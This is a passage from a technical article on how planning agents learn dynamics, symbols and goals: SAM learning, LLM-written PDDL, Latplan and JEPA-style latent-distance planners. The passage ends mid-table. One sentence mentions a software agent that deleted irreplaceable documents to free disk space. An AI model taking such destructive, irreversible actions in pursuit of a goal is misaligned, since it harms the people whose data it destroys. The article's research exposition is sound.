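- Trace 2, lights on: the robot and the crate are at the shelf and the robot does push(crate, shelf, dock).
- Trace 3, lights off: the crate is in the aisle and the robot does goto(charger, aisle), then push(crate, aisle, shelf).

| After | Preconditions of goto(x, y) | Preconditions of push(u, x, y) |
|---|---|---|
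| No traces | 3 facts and their negations | 5 facts and their negations |
| Trace 1 | robot_at(x), not robot_at(y), lights_on | Unchanged |
| Trace 2 | Unchanged | robot_at(x), at(u, x), not robot_at(y), not at(u, y), lights_on |
| Trace 3 | robot_at(x), not robot_at(y) | robot_at(x), at(u, x), not robot_at(y), not at(u, y) |

The algorithm learns the effects of goto from trace 1 and those of push from trace 2. The final model matches the handwritten one except for the extra "not" preconditions, which do no harm here because neither the robot nor the crate is ever in two places. After trace 2, the model still allows pushing only with the lights on. This restriction is wrong but overly cautious, so the planner would find no plan at night.

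The algorithm can also miss an effect without making a wrong prediction. Suppose every push triggers a motion sensor that turns the lights on. In trace 2 the lights are already on, so nothing changes and the algorithm records no effect. But lights_on is still a precondition at that point, so the model allows a push only where the lights are on, and it correctly predicts that they will be on afterwards. A trace that starts with the lights off removes the precondition and reveals the effect in the same step.

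### What the guarantee covers

Juba and colleagues call a learned model safe if every action it allows in a state is possible there and has exactly the predicted result. They prove that SAM learning returns a safe model, so any plan made with it will reach the goal. A model can agree with every trace it was learned from and still be unsafe. For example, a model with the right effects but no preconditions would let the planner push a crate that is on the other side of the building.

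The cost of this caution is that the planner may find no plan for a problem the robot could solve. To keep the share of such problems below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have m traces, where

m ≥ (L ln 3 + ln(1/δ)) / ε

L is the number of places in the model that a fact could fill. The crate robot has three candidate facts for goto and five for push, and each could be a precondition or an effect, so L = 16. Each place holds the fact, its negation or nothing, which makes 3^16 possible models. A model that is too restrictive for more than a share ε of problems has at most a (1 − ε)^m chance of not being ruled out by m random traces, and summing this chance over all the models gives the formula. With ε and δ both at 5%, the crate robot needs 412 traces. Adding crates or shelves doesn't increase this number.

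In tests on twelve standard planning domains, Juba and colleagues needed far fewer traces than that bound. They recovered the correct model from one or two traces each time, although these were error-free traces that a planner had generated from the true model.

The guarantee assumes that an action always has the same result in the same state, that the robot observes every fact correctly, and that future problems resemble those in the traces. Juba and colleagues consider the first two assumptions reasonable for video games and for warehouses with reliable sensors. A bolted crate would violate the first assumption. Without a predicate for "bolted", a state with a bolted crate and a state with a loose one would have the same description, but pushing the crate would have different results. SAM learning never removes an effect it has learned, so the model would keep predicting that the push works.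 This is the qualification problem again, and more traces won't solve it.

"Safe" also means only that the plan will work, not that it will do no harm. The software agent that deleted irreplaceable documents to free disk space already had a perfect model. The guarantee also applies only to facts as the grounding code reports them. If the position sensor was off by three metres in every trace, the algorithm could learn a model that fits the readings perfectly even though the readings are wrong.

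### Dynamics written by a language model

A language model can draft the dynamics from a written description, without any traces. It usually writes in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the standard notation. A PDDL domain file contains the predicates and actions, and a problem file contains the objects, the starting state and the goal. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 example in which Lin Guan and colleagues improved a language model's drafts using PDDL-checking software and human corrections.

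Newer systems don't rely on people for this. *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model tools for editing the two files, checking their syntax and running a planner. Another tool uses a language model that doesn't see the PDDL to compare the resulting plan with the original description. This check can catch, for instance, a plan that pulls a ring off a peg while another ring is on top of it. The system can repeat this loop up to 50 times.

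Laule and colleagues tested the system on 106 problems from four domains. They counted a plan as a success only if it ran in a separate simulator and ended in the intended state. The system succeeded on 89.6% of the problems, compared with at most 45.3% for earlier PDDL-writing methods, which they had adapted for the test, and at most 74.5% for language models that wrote plans directly.

This is good evidence that a language model can do much of the work of describing actions, at least in small, fully observable worlds. It is weaker evidence about goals, because the model also invented the predicates and wrote the goal in them, and a plan can reach the intended state even if the written goal is too permissive. Laule and colleagues accordingly do not claim that their files are equivalent to the reference files.

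### Dynamics learned as a program

PDDL is awkward for worlds where chance matters, so some researchers have language models write the dynamics as ordinary code. WorldCoder, a 2024 forerunner, produces a single Python program and has a language model debug it whenever it contradicts an observation. WorldCoder assumes the world is deterministic.

*One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) dropped that assumption. Its system, OneLife, learns the rules of Crafter, a survival game in which a player gathers materials, makes tools and fights zombies. OneLife learns from a single episode of play and gets no reward. Another language model plays the game, instructed to discover as many of its mechanics as it can.

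For every change it observes, OneLife has a language model write a small "law" with a precondition and an effect. One law applies when the player faces stone and holds a pickaxe. It adds one stone to the inventory and turns the tile into grass. Many laws are wrong or conflict with others, so OneLife fits a weight to each. To predict a zombie's next position, for example, it multiplies the probabilities from all the laws that apply, each raised to the power of that law's weight, so a law with weight zero has no influence.

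Khan and colleagues tested whether OneLife could pick the true next state from 7 to 11 candidates, the rest of which broke the game's rules. It ranked the true state first 18.7% of the time, more often than random guessing (8.5%) or WorldCoder (0%), but was still wrong in most cases.

They also used the model to compare plans in three scenarios:

| Scenario and measure | Better plan | Worse plan | True scores | Scores in OneLife |
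|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zombie Fighter, damage rate | Make a sword, then fight | Fight at once | 2.0 and 1.0 | 2.03 and 1.67 |
| Stone Miner, stone collected | Make a pickaxe, then mine | Mine at once | 3.0 and 0.0 | 3.0 and 0.0 |
| Sword Maker, swords made | Reuse one crafting table | Place a new table each time | 4.0 and 2.0 | 4.0 and 2.0 |

OneLife ranked the right plan higher in all three comparisons, with plans that averaged up to 33 steps. But random guessing would get all three right one time in eight, and people had written both plans in each comparison, so the model never had to search for one. A planner that searched thousands of plans would have many more chances to exploit an error like the inflated 1.67 for fighting immediately.

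The goals kept their meaning. "Stone collected" depends on an inventory count that the game reports, and nothing OneLife learned could change how the game counts stones. An engineer can also read and correct a faulty law, which is much harder with a neural network's weights.

### From a spoken request to a formula

A warehouse worker will probably say "take that crate to the dock" and let a language model write the formula. This adds a risk unrelated to the dynamics, because the formula may be valid and achievable but not match the request.

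Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Planetarium*, showed how large that difference could be. They asked language models to turn descriptions into PDDL problem files, given the domain file. Two correct files can look different, for example when one states facts that the other only implies. Their checker fills in everything that must be true whenever the goal holds, then looks for a renaming of the objects that makes the files identical. Of the files GPT-4o wrote, 96.1% were valid PDDL and 94.4% were solvable, but only 24.8% were correct. Not all the errors were in the goals, since the files also contain starting states, and some errors came from object types that the domain didn't use.

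Stronger models have nearly closed this gap on the same kind of problem. Rosa and colleagues tested models on samples of about 60 Planetarium problems, allowing up to two rounds of repair. GPT-5.5 got 93% to 98% right, depending on the prompt, and Opus 4.7 got all of them right. However, the problem descriptions are fairly formal and close in structure to the PDDL the models should produce.

The results are much less clear for problems with durations and quantities. The two models passed the automatic checks on 93% to 100% of these problems, but only 7% to 25% of their files matched the reference. The files that didn't match aren't necessarily wrong, because the comparison is strict and there was no checker for equivalent meaning. One of the automatic checks was a language model acting as a critic. When Rosa and colleagues inspected 24 files from their main experiments by hand, they agreed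 with the critic's output on only 13.

Repair can also make a file less faithful to the original request. The model is told to produce a problem that is both faithful and solvable, but it can make a problem solvable by changing its goal. With GPT-4.1-mini on three other domains, the share of files that matched the reference fell from 67% to 57% after repair. The number of altered files that had become wrong is unknown.

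Some requests, such as asking this robot to deliver the crate upright, have no correct translation. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) tested models on 90 informal goals from staff at their planning company. The available predicates could not express half of these goals. Six models from 2025 handled 92% to 96% of the goals correctly, but each wrote a formula for two to four of the 45 impossible requests, even though the prompt told them to say when a goal could not be expressed. An earlier prompt, which gave no examples of why a goal might be inexpressible, often produced such formulas.

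In the warehouse, the goal could lose the word "upright" and become at(crate, dock). That goal is readable and achievable, but it isn't what the worker asked for. Explicit goals help here because the worker can read the formula, or a plain-English version of it, and catch the omission before the robot moves.

### Someone still has to choose the predicates

Much of the old knowledge acquisition bottleneck is removed before any of this learning starts. The traces for SAM learning have states already written as facts. Khan and colleagues had to rebuild Crafter to output positions, inventories and terrain in a structured form. *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (Oswald, Oblinsky and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write domain files, but supplies it with descriptions of the actions and at least some of the predicates. PDDLCoder chooses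 its own predicates, but its problems are text that already specifies which ring is on which peg, information a robot would have to work out from a camera image.

A missing predicate also limits what the robot can learn about harm. Suppose nobody was standing at the destination in any recorded push. If the vocabulary includes person_at(y), SAM learning keeps "not person_at(y)" as a precondition, and the planner will not push a crate towards someone. Without that predicate and a detector for it, the push action learned from the same traces has no precondition about people.

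## What happens to a goal when the symbols are learned too?

Some researchers have also tried having the agent derive its own list of facts from images, so that people don't have to choose predicates and ground them. The planner needs little change, because STRIPS-style search works on any list of facts that are either true or false. The goal is harder to express, because it now has to be written using facts that no person chose.

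### How Latplan gets from pictures to a plan

Asai and Fukunaga (2017), in *Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space*, introduced Latplan, a system that solves puzzles from images alone. Asai, Kajino and colleagues (2021) developed it further in a longer paper with the same main title. One of its tasks is the 8-puzzle, where a player slides eight numbered tiles around a 3×3 grid with one empty cell. Latplan's training data are pairs of images, each showing the puzzle before and after a move. The data don't identify the moves, and nothing in the program refers to tiles or a grid. The system works in five steps:

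1. A neural network called an encoder turns each image into a list of bits, and a second network, the decoder, turns the bits back into an image. Training adjusts both until the rebuilt image closely matches the original, so the bits have to preserve whatever the decoder needs to redraw the scene.
2. Latplan compares the bits before and after each move and sorts the changes into actions. Each action gets preconditions and effects, written in PDDL like those of a handwritten model. The later versions train the encoder and the action rules together, which favours bits that change in ways such rules can describe.
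3. A user supplies one image of the present state and one of the desired state. The encoder turns both into bits, and the bits of the second image become the goal formula.
4. An ordinary planner searches for actions that lead from the first list of bits to the second.
5. The decoder turns every state along the plan into an image, so that a person or a robot can follow it.

The 8-puzzle allows 967,680 moves between arrangements, and Asai and colleagues sampled only 5,000 of them as data. For a 15-puzzle cut from a photograph of a monkey, Latplan found a 14-step plan that was optimal under its learned model.

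Latplan gets around the knowledge acquisition bottleneck for puzzles like these, because nobody wrote the vocabulary, the grounding or the dynamics. But the conditions were favourable, since each image shows the complete state, each action has a predictable result, and the training images come from across the set of possible states.

### A goal that nobody can read

The goal formula for the 15-puzzle looks like this, with most of its 200 facts left out:

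```
(and (z3) (not (z7)) ... (z199))
```

This is an explicit goal, and a user can replace it without retraining anything. But nobody knows what z17 stands for. It might be true when a certain tile is in the top row, or when two unrelated patches of the image are both dark. Asai and colleagues acknowledge that the network determines what each bit means, and that this meaning need not match any human concept.

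The rest of the model is equally hard to read. The 8-puzzle has 362,880 arrangements, counting those that legal moves can't reach, so 19 bits could give each one its own code. In the version with handwritten digits, Latplan used 225 bits. It also learned 1,665 actions, whereas writing one by hand for each tile and each pair of neighbouring cells would take 192. An average move changes about seven bits, but an average action lists about 59 effects, most of which set bits to false. *Plausibility-Based Heuristics for Latent Space Classical Planning* (2023) adds that an agent can't directly carry out a plan in this form and needs the decoded images.

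A person can still inspect the goal by decoding its bits into a picture, and can edit it by supplying another picture. Changing the formula itself is impractical. The goal at(crate, dock) leaves open where the robot ends up and whether the lights are on, but an encoded photograph of the warehouse fixes both. To leave the robot's position open, an engineer would have to delete the bits that describe the robot, but the engineer doesn't know which bits those are, and some may depend on both the robot and the crate. Asai and colleagues list this restriction to a single goal state among Latplan's limitations. They also note that adding an object requires retraining, so a second crate would require a new vocabulary.

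Latplan was designed to avoid symbols supplied by people. The philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi call a system "parasitic" if it only grounds such symbols, because they already divide the world into human categories. By that standard, Latplan is more independent than the warehouse robot, whose symbols were written by hand. But at(crate, dock) was readable because it used those human categories.

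### One scene, two codes

A learned code can also change when the scene has not. Suppose the warehouse encoder produces four bits, z0 to z3. A photograph of the crate at the shelf gives 0011, and one taken after a push gives 0101. Asai and colleagues use the same two codes to show how Latplan's simplest version builds an action from one pair of images:

```
push_1
  precondition:  not z0, not z1, z2, z3
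  delete:        z2
  add:           z1
```

Now a manager photographs a crate on the dock to use as the goal. Grain in the picture flips z0, so the goal becomes 1101. The action push_1 leads from the shelf to 0101, which isn't the goal. No action makes z0 true, so the planner reports that the problem has no solution, although one push would put the crate where the manager wants it.

Decoding the goal would not reveal the mistake. The bits that flip most easily tend to be ones the decoder has learned to ignore, so 0101 and 1101 can produce the same picture. Small errors in the reading mattered less with the handwritten rule, because most of them fell within its one-metre tolerance.

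Asai and Kajino (2019) named this the symbol stability problem in *Towards Stable Symbol Grounding with Zero-Suppressed State AutoEncoder* and traced it to two sources. The first is that the encoder computes a probability for each bit and then draws the bit at random, so the same image can get different codes. They removed this source by always taking the more probable value after training. The second is noise in the image, which can flip a bit whose probability is close to one half.

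The standard training objective makes the problem worse because one of its terms pushes each bit towards an equal chance of being 0 or 1 unless the image favours one value. Asai and Kajino discovered that the original Latplan code had the sign of this term reversed. The code had therefore discouraged random bits by accident, which they consider key to Latplan's early success.

Their remedy adds a penalty for every bit that is true, so a bit that the decoder doesn't need settles at zero. In the warehouse example, z0 would stay at 0 and both photographs of the crate on the dock would give 0101. To test the remedy, they gave the planner every possible transition in five puzzles. A failure would then come from the codes and not from missing action rules. The table shows how many of 100 problems Latplan solved for each kind of noise in the start and goal images:

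| Noise in the images | Code length | Original encoder | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36, 64 or 100 bits | 100 | 100 |
| Black and white specks | 36 bits | 90 | 84 |
| Black and white specks | 64 bits | 54 | 89 |
| Black and white specks | 100 bits | 48 | 94 |
| Gaussian (random grain) | 36 bits | 14 | 43 |
| Gaussian (random grain) | 64 bits | 6 | 48 |
| Gaussian (random grain) | 100 bits | 6 | 33 |

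Asai and Kajino attribute the failures to start and goal codes that no transition connected to the other states. The penalty helped greatly in most rows, but more than half of the problems with Gaussian noise remained unsolved. These tests used strong noise. In another comparison, with half as much noise and a learned action model, Latplan solved 266 problems with the penalty and 262 without it.

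The results for the handwritten-digit puzzle suggest that steady bits are not enough to make the problems solvable. With 100 bits, the penalty reduced the average variance of a bit across noisy copies of an image from 0.0086 to 0.0000037. Yet Latplan solved none of that puzzle's 20 problems with Gaussian noise, with or without the penalty. One possible reason is that variance measures only whether the noisy copies' codes agree. The copies could all get the same code, but it could still differ from the clean image's code, which is the one used in the action rules.

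### Symbols chosen for what the robot can do

Latplan's bits only need to be useful for redrawing pictures and predicting changes. George Konidaris, Leslie Kaelbling and Tomás Lozano-Pérez instead started from skills they assumed the robot already had, such as driving to a crate or pushing it until it touches the dock's bumper. In *Constructing Abstraction Hierarchies Using a Skill-Symbol Loop*, Konidaris (2015) sums up their question as how to build a symbolic representation for planning with a given set of skills.

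Their answer uses two things about each skill: the set of states in which it can start, and the states in which it can leave the world. To check a plan made of skills o₁, o₂ and so on, let Z₀ be the set of states the robot might be in at the beginning. After each skill, the planner works out a new set:

Zᵢ = the states that oᵢ can lead to from Zᵢ₋₁

The robot can carry out the whole plan if Zᵢ₋₁ lies inside the start set of oᵢ at every step. For example, it can drive to a crate and then push it if the drive always ends with the robot beside the crate and the push can start from any such position. Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez proved that being able to represent these sets is necessary and sufficient for checking every plan the robot could make from its skills. Each symbol labels one such set, and a classifier tests whether a state belongs to it.

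This vocabulary can omit what a person cares about. Suppose the robot can push a crate whether it is upright or on its side, and no other skill depends on the difference. Planning with these skills never requires a symbol for "upright", so the procedure need not create one. The handwritten vocabulary had the same gap, but here the gap can exist even when the symbols are proven sufficient. The proof is about whether the robot can carry out a plan, not which results people want to request.

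Even a learned symbol that looks right may differ slightly in meaning from what people intend. The robot's push ends when the crate touches the bumper, so the learned symbol covers only states where the crate is against the bumper. Staff may also count a crate in the middle of the loading bay as "at the dock". A designer can add the missing goal as an imaginary skill that can start only when the goal holds, and the planner will then check whether plans achieve it. But the designer has to supply a classifier for the states where the goal holds, which is part of the work that learning was supposed to remove.

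The vocabulary also depends on the robot's current skills. Konidaris points out that adding new skills must result in a new representation, and he proposes that the robot alternate between learning skills and building symbols for them. *Learning High-Level Planning Symbols from Intrinsically Motivated Experience* (2019) applied the symbol-building procedure to an agent that had discovered its own goals and learned its own skills, so people had specified even less of the vocabulary. *Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning* (2025) reverses the usual order and learns symbols from demonstrations before it learns skills. It describes the common objective of the earlier methods as finding symbols that can generate plans from predefined skills, which does not require that people understand the symbols.

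### Names from a vision-language model

A vision-language model, which takes in images and text and responds in text, can give the learned symbols names in words. In *From Pixels to Predicates*, a project that included Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, such a model proposes candidate predicates from a few demonstrations of a task. It also labels each predicate true or false from the images, and a search then keeps a small set useful for planning. VisualPredicator writes its predicates as short programs that can query such a model about an image. ExoPredicator, a later system, also learns about processes that continue without the robot, such as water heating up.

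For the warehouse, such a system might propose on_dock(crate) and evaluate it by having the model answer "Is the crate on the dock?" People can read the goal again, and nobody had to write the predicate. Because the model learned from text and images that people made, the words probably also keep much of their ordinary meaning, whereas a Latplan bit has no such connection to how people speak.

Two of the earlier difficulties remain. First, if the search keeps only predicates that help with planning, it can discard one that a person wants to use in a goal, unless the designer protects it. Second, the model's answer is still the output of a learned classifier. If half the crate hangs over the edge of the dock, the answer may depend on the camera angle, and an engineer has no one-metre threshold to look up. Giving a predicate an English name doesn't prevent this instability. Asai and Kajino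 argue that any system that grounds symbols in noisy observations can have unstable symbols.

### A replaceable goal over fixed concepts

People can also keep the names by choosing them in advance and having the agent learn only which images they apply to. Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues (2026) built such a system in *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* and tested it on two games. In Two Rooms, the player has to avoid lava, open a door by stepping on a button, and reach a goal square in the other room. In Ice Slider, the player slides in a straight line until a rock or the edge of the board stops it.

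Two Rooms has six concepts: agent, goal, wall, lava, button and door. For every cell of the board, the encoder gives each concept a degree of truth between 0 and 1. People wrote both the vocabulary and the rules for how the game changes from step to step, so only the grounding is learned. This is the reverse of the systems in which the robot learned its dynamics and an engineer wrote the grounding.

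The training data don't identify the objects in an image. Each recorded game of Two Rooms comes with three yes-or-no labels for whether the agent reached the goal, whether it stepped on lava, and whether the door opened. The encoder has to learn the rest from rules such as "if the agent moves right but stays in the same cell, the cell to its right contains a wall." Andreoni and colleagues compute a degree of truth for each rule, for example by replacing "and" with multiplication, so that training can adjust the encoder to make the rules and labels fit better.

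The goal is a formula over the same concepts. F at_goal means that at some point the agent is in the same cell as the goal. The planner encodes the first image, predicts the effects of candidate actions with the handwritten rules, and adjusts the actions to make the formula as true as possible. An operator could replace the formula with F door_open, which means that the door is open at some point, without retraining the encoder. The operator could not request anything outside the six concepts.

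With its better planning method, the system solved 96.3% of the problems in the hardest standard version of Two Rooms and all of those in Ice Slider. Andreoni and colleagues then changed Two Rooms so that the door opened and closed at every step once the player pressed the button. After they replaced the handwritten rules but kept the encoder, the system solved 94.9% of the new problems. LeWorldModel, a neural world model without named concepts, solved 7.2% of these problems and 69.1% of those in Ice Slider.

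Much of this advantage comes from the rules. LeWorldModel had to learn its dynamics from data, while its competitor had an exact description of each game, including the altered one. Few engineers could write such a description of a warehouse, so the comparison is weak evidence about which approach would suit a warehouse better. Andreoni and colleagues also didn't directly test whether the goal could be replaced. They changed the layout and the rules, but the goal was F at_goal in all the planning tests. Given their design, other formulas would plausibly work equally well.

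### The label and the classifier

In the same experiments, Andreoni and colleagues measured how well the encoder's symbols match the concepts they are named after. They used an F1 score, which is 1 if the encoder finds every instance of a concept and raises no false alarms. With 200 or more recorded games, the full system scored 1.00 in both Ice Slider and Two Rooms. With 50, it scored 1.00 in Ice Slider and 0.98 in Two Rooms. These images are easy, however, because the encoder is given the grid and processes each square separately.

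They then removed two safeguards from the training, one at a time. The first stops training from changing the "if" part of rules of the form "if A, then B". Without it, training can satisfy a rule by making A false instead of making B true. For example, an encoder that detects no agent in any cell satisfies the rule about walls, because the "if" part never applies. Removing this safeguard lowered the average score in Two Rooms to 0.25, even with 3,200 recorded games. The second safeguard stops the encoder from settling on definite answers too early, and without it the score was 0.63.

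In the failed versions, the concepts are still called "agent" and "goal", and F at_goal is as easy to read as before. Someone reading only the formula could not tell a good encoder from a bad one, because a concept's name shows what the designer meant, but the classifier behind it determines which scenes it applies to.

These failures were at least detectable, because the faulty encoders also broke the rules. For instance, an encoder that finds no agent violates another rule, which requires exactly one agent in each image. Andreoni and colleagues warn that weaker knowledge may allow "reasoning shortcuts", in which an encoder satisfies all the rules with the wrong concepts. Suppose the warehouse rules say only that there is one dock and one shelf, that neither moves, and that a crate can rest on either. An encoder that swaps the dock and the shelf breaks none of these rules. An operator could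 enter at(crate, dock), the planner could find a valid plan, and the robot would deliver the crate to the shelf.

A threshold can be checked with a tape measure. The closest equivalent for a learned classifier is to compare its output with the correct labels for a set of images, as the F1 scores do. Andreoni and colleagues could get those labels from the program that generated the games. In a warehouse, someone would have to label photographs by hand and decide, for example, whether a crate halfway up the ramp is at the dock. Even a perfect score would be evidence only about scenes like those in the photographs.

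## What does a planner pursue when its goal is an image or an embedding?

Latplan has to match its goal bit for bit. Many newer systems encode each image as a vector of real numbers, which is a point in the latent space. The vector for the goal is called the goal embedding, and the planner searches for actions whose predicted outcome is as close to it as possible. Noise in the goal image then moves the goal slightly instead of making it unreachable. In these systems, which outcomes count as close to the goal depends largely on what the encoder happened to learn.

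### How LeWorldModel plans

In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) trained two neural networks, an encoder and a predictor, on recordings of simulated robots and other moving agents. The encoder turns a camera frame into a vector of 192 numbers. The predictor uses this vector and an action to predict the vector for the next frame. The recordings contain images and actions but no rewards or task descriptions.

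Training reduces the squared error between the predicted vector and the one the encoder produces for the actual next frame. If this were the only term, the encoder could make every prediction correct by giving every image the same vector. Maes and colleagues prevent this with a second term that spreads the vectors out into a bell-curve distribution. Neither term refers to crates, docks or anything else that a person's goal might involve.

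This type of model is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). Yann LeCun, a co-author, introduced it in 2022 and has argued that agents that plan toward a given objective are controllable by design.

In the warehouse, an operator would supply a photograph of the crate on the dock. The system would then plan like this:

1. The encoder turns the current camera frame into the vector z₁ and the goal photograph into the vector z_g.
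2. The planner draws 300 random action sequences. Each has five steps, and each step bundles five movements, so a sequence covers 25 movements.
3. For every sequence, the predictor starts from z₁ and works out the vector ẑ_H that it expects at the end.
4. The planner gives every sequence a cost, C = ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖². It subtracts one vector from the other number by number, squares the differences and adds them up.
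5. The planner keeps the 30 sequences with the lowest cost and draws 300 new ones around their average. It does this for up to 30 rounds on the Push-T task and 10 on the others.
6. The robot carries out the whole resulting plan, takes a new frame and starts again.

Steps 2 to 5 are the cross-entropy method, a standard search technique that usually finds a good plan but can miss the best one. On Push-T it tries up to 9,000 sequences per plan, which takes LeWorldModel less than a second.

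In Push-T, a simulated agent pushes a T-shaped block to a given position and angle. LeWorldModel succeeded in 96% of the test episodes. *Spoofing the Latent State* (Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the 96% result on the same episodes but got 85% to 87% on other sets of episodes.

Success also depends heavily on the search method. Maes and colleagues kept the model and the distance measure but replaced the cross-entropy method with each of three methods that adjust the actions step by step to reduce the distance. Success fell to 84%, 67% and 26%.

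### Other encoders and real robots

*DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) had earlier used the same kind of objective with DINOv2, an encoder that other researchers had trained on a large collection of photographs. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) applies the approach to real robot arms. Its planning version, V-JEPA 2-AC, combines a frozen video encoder with a predictor trained on about 62 hours of robot recordings.

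| System | Encoder | Distance to the goal | Where tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | Learned together with the predictor, 192 numbers per image | Sum of squared differences | Simulation |
| DINO-WM | Trained beforehand, one vector for each patch of the image | Mean of squared differences | Simulation |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | Trained beforehand, about 360,000 numbers per image | Sum of absolute differences | Robot arms in two laboratories |

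DINO-WM reached the goal in 98% of trials in a maze, 96% in a room with a wall, 92% with a simulated arm and 90% on Push-T. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the patch vectors with a single DINO vector summarizing the whole image, Push-T success fell to 44%. The goal was still the same kind of picture, but the single vector was apparently a much poorer target. The full system succeeded in only 34% of trials with blocks of shapes absent from the training data.

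V-JEPA 2-AC carries out only the first action of each plan before observing the scene again, and it needs about 16 seconds per action. It was tested in two laboratories that do not appear in its training data. Across 20 trials per task, the arm always reached a position shown in the goal image. It grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%, and it picked up and placed the cup in 80% and the box in 65%. The box results are hard to reconcile because a robot has to grasp a box before it can place it. The two tests may have used different criteria for a successful grasp. Octo, a policy trained by imitation, picked up and placed the cup in 15% of trials and the box in 10%.

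Those pick-and-place tasks required three goal images, showing the object in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place. The planner pursued them in turn for 4, 10 and 4 steps. A STRIPS planner works out such intermediate goals itself, but in this test people had to supply the images and set how long the planner pursued each one. *V-JEPA 2* explains that without the intermediate images, the planner would have to plan further ahead, where prediction errors build up and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially.

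### The photograph and the distance

A goal photograph is easy for a person to read, but the planner compares vectors computed from images and chooses the outcome whose vector is closest to the goal's. Its effective goal is therefore the photograph together with the learned distance.

Suppose an encoder describes the warehouse with just two numbers: the robot's position in metres and one tenth of the crate's position in metres. The goal photograph shows the crate on the dock and the robot beside the charger. The planner has two candidate plans:

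| Predicted outcome | Robot's error | Crate's error | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A delivers the crate | 2 m | 0 m | 2² + 0² = 4 |
| Plan B leaves the crate where it is | 0 m | 5 m | 0² + 0.5² = 0.25 |

The planner chooses plan B, which puts the robot in the right place but leaves the crate five metres short. The predictions are accurate, and the search has found the plan with the smallest distance to the goal. The photograph shows the crate on the dock, but the distance measure gives the crate too little weight. As in Latplan, the photograph also specifies the robot's position, which the operator never asked for.

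The encoder can also lose a detail that the photograph shows. Maes and colleagues tested this by training small networks to recover physical facts from LeWorldModel's vectors. In a task where an arm moves a cube, the cube's recovered position had a correlation of at least 0.997 with its true position, but the correlation for its angle was at most 0.16. A goal image might show the cube at a particular angle, but the planner would have almost no reason to turn it.

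This failure is harder to notice than the missing predicate for "upright", which an operator discovers when they try to write the goal. The operator can always supply a photograph of an upright crate, and the system will accept it even if the encoder does not capture the crate's orientation.

Colour may be another such detail. Maes and colleagues changed recordings partway through and measured how far the next vector was from the predicted one. The error rose sharply in all three environments when an object jumped to a new place, but the rise was smaller and not statistically significant when an object changed colour. If the encoder responds that weakly to colour, the robot could fetch a blue crate when given a photograph of a red one on the dock.

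A single photograph can't express some goals. "Take the crate to any dock" has several acceptable outcomes, but a photograph shows only one. A designer could supply a photograph of every dock and use the smallest distance, although each photograph would still specify irrelevant details. "Never block the fire exit" is harder, because LeWorldModel's cost depends only on the last predicted vector. A designer could add a cost for the earlier steps, but would need some way to recognise a blocked exit from any angle, with any object in front of it.

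### What the distance measures on Push-T

Nobody chose the weights in LeWorldModel's distance, so they have to be measured. Bhosikar and colleagues took 4,000 Push-T scenes, redrew each in the simulator with one thing changed, and recorded how far the vector moved. For comparison, two unrelated scenes are typically 19.7 apart.

Moving the block by one pixel moved the vector by 0.82 on average, while moving the agent by one pixel moved it by 0.28. In a swap test, giving one scene the block position and angle of another reproduced 99% of the average squared distance between the two original scenes. Swapping the agent's position instead reproduced 44%. These shares come from separate tests and overlap, so they don't add up to 100%.

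This is fortunate for Push-T, since the user wants the block moved. But the agent's position still has a sizeable effect, and another encoder trained on other recordings might not give more weight to the right object.

In *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had judged the same model much less favourably. They ranked pairs of scenes by the distance between their vectors, and again by how much their true states differed. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.13, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. They concluded that the vectors can contain information about the task that barely affects the distance between them.

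Their explanation uses metric leverage, their term for how much one direction in the latent space contributes to the squared distance between two random scenes. It equals 2λ, where λ is the variance of the vectors along that direction. In the two-number example, the crate's position has low leverage because the encoder divides it by ten. A program can recover the position exactly by multiplying by ten, but the planner computes distance from the scaled-down number. Hu and colleagues proved that vectors can allow perfect recovery of the state even when distances between them have almost no correlation with distances between states.

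Bhosikar and colleagues got a similarly low figure over all pairs, 0.16, but they dispute what it means. In their measurements the distance grows quickly as the block moves and then levels off. After 16 pixels it has reached 59% of the distance between unrelated scenes, and after 32 pixels 88%, in an image 224 pixels wide. Most random pairs are already near this ceiling, where the ranking carries little information. The correlation is higher among scenes that resemble each other:

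| Pairs of scenes | Typical gap between the blocks | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51 pixels | 0.16 |
| Closest 5% | 14 pixels | 0.41 |
| Closest 0.1% | 4 pixels | 0.57 |
| Remaining 95% | 53 pixels | 0.11 |

The swap test is strong evidence that the block substantially affects the distance. The low overall correlation is still a defect, because a planner must also compare outcomes far from the goal. A warehouse robot using this distance might position a crate well near the dock, but have little basis for preferring a plan that leaves the crate 10 metres away to one that leaves it 20 metres away. The standard Push-T test hardly exposes this weakness, because its goals are only 25 movements from the start.

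The levelling-off is not inevitable, since Hu and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.70 for DINO-WM on the same task. Even so, DINO-WM solved 51.7% of their Push-T problems, compared with 63.9% for LeWorldModel, averaged over several search budgets, some of them small. DINO-WM's predictions on this task had about eight times the relative error of LeWorldModel's, which may explain its lower score, because a distance that ranks outcomes correctly is of limited use when the planner applies it to wrongly predicted outcomes.

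### Repairs to the distance

Researchers proposed many repairs in 2026, most of them meant to help the planner reach its goal. Such repairs don't necessarily make the goal easier for a person to read.

Hu and colleagues added a term to LeWorldModel's training that rewards agreement between distances in the latent space and distances between true states. They call the method SCALE. For comparison, they trained another version with a readout, an extra network that has to recover the state from the vector. Both versions used the simulator's record of the true state during training only. The table shows the percentage of problems solved with an improved form of the cross-entropy method:

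| Task | LeWorldModel | With SCALE | With a readout |
|---|---|---|---|
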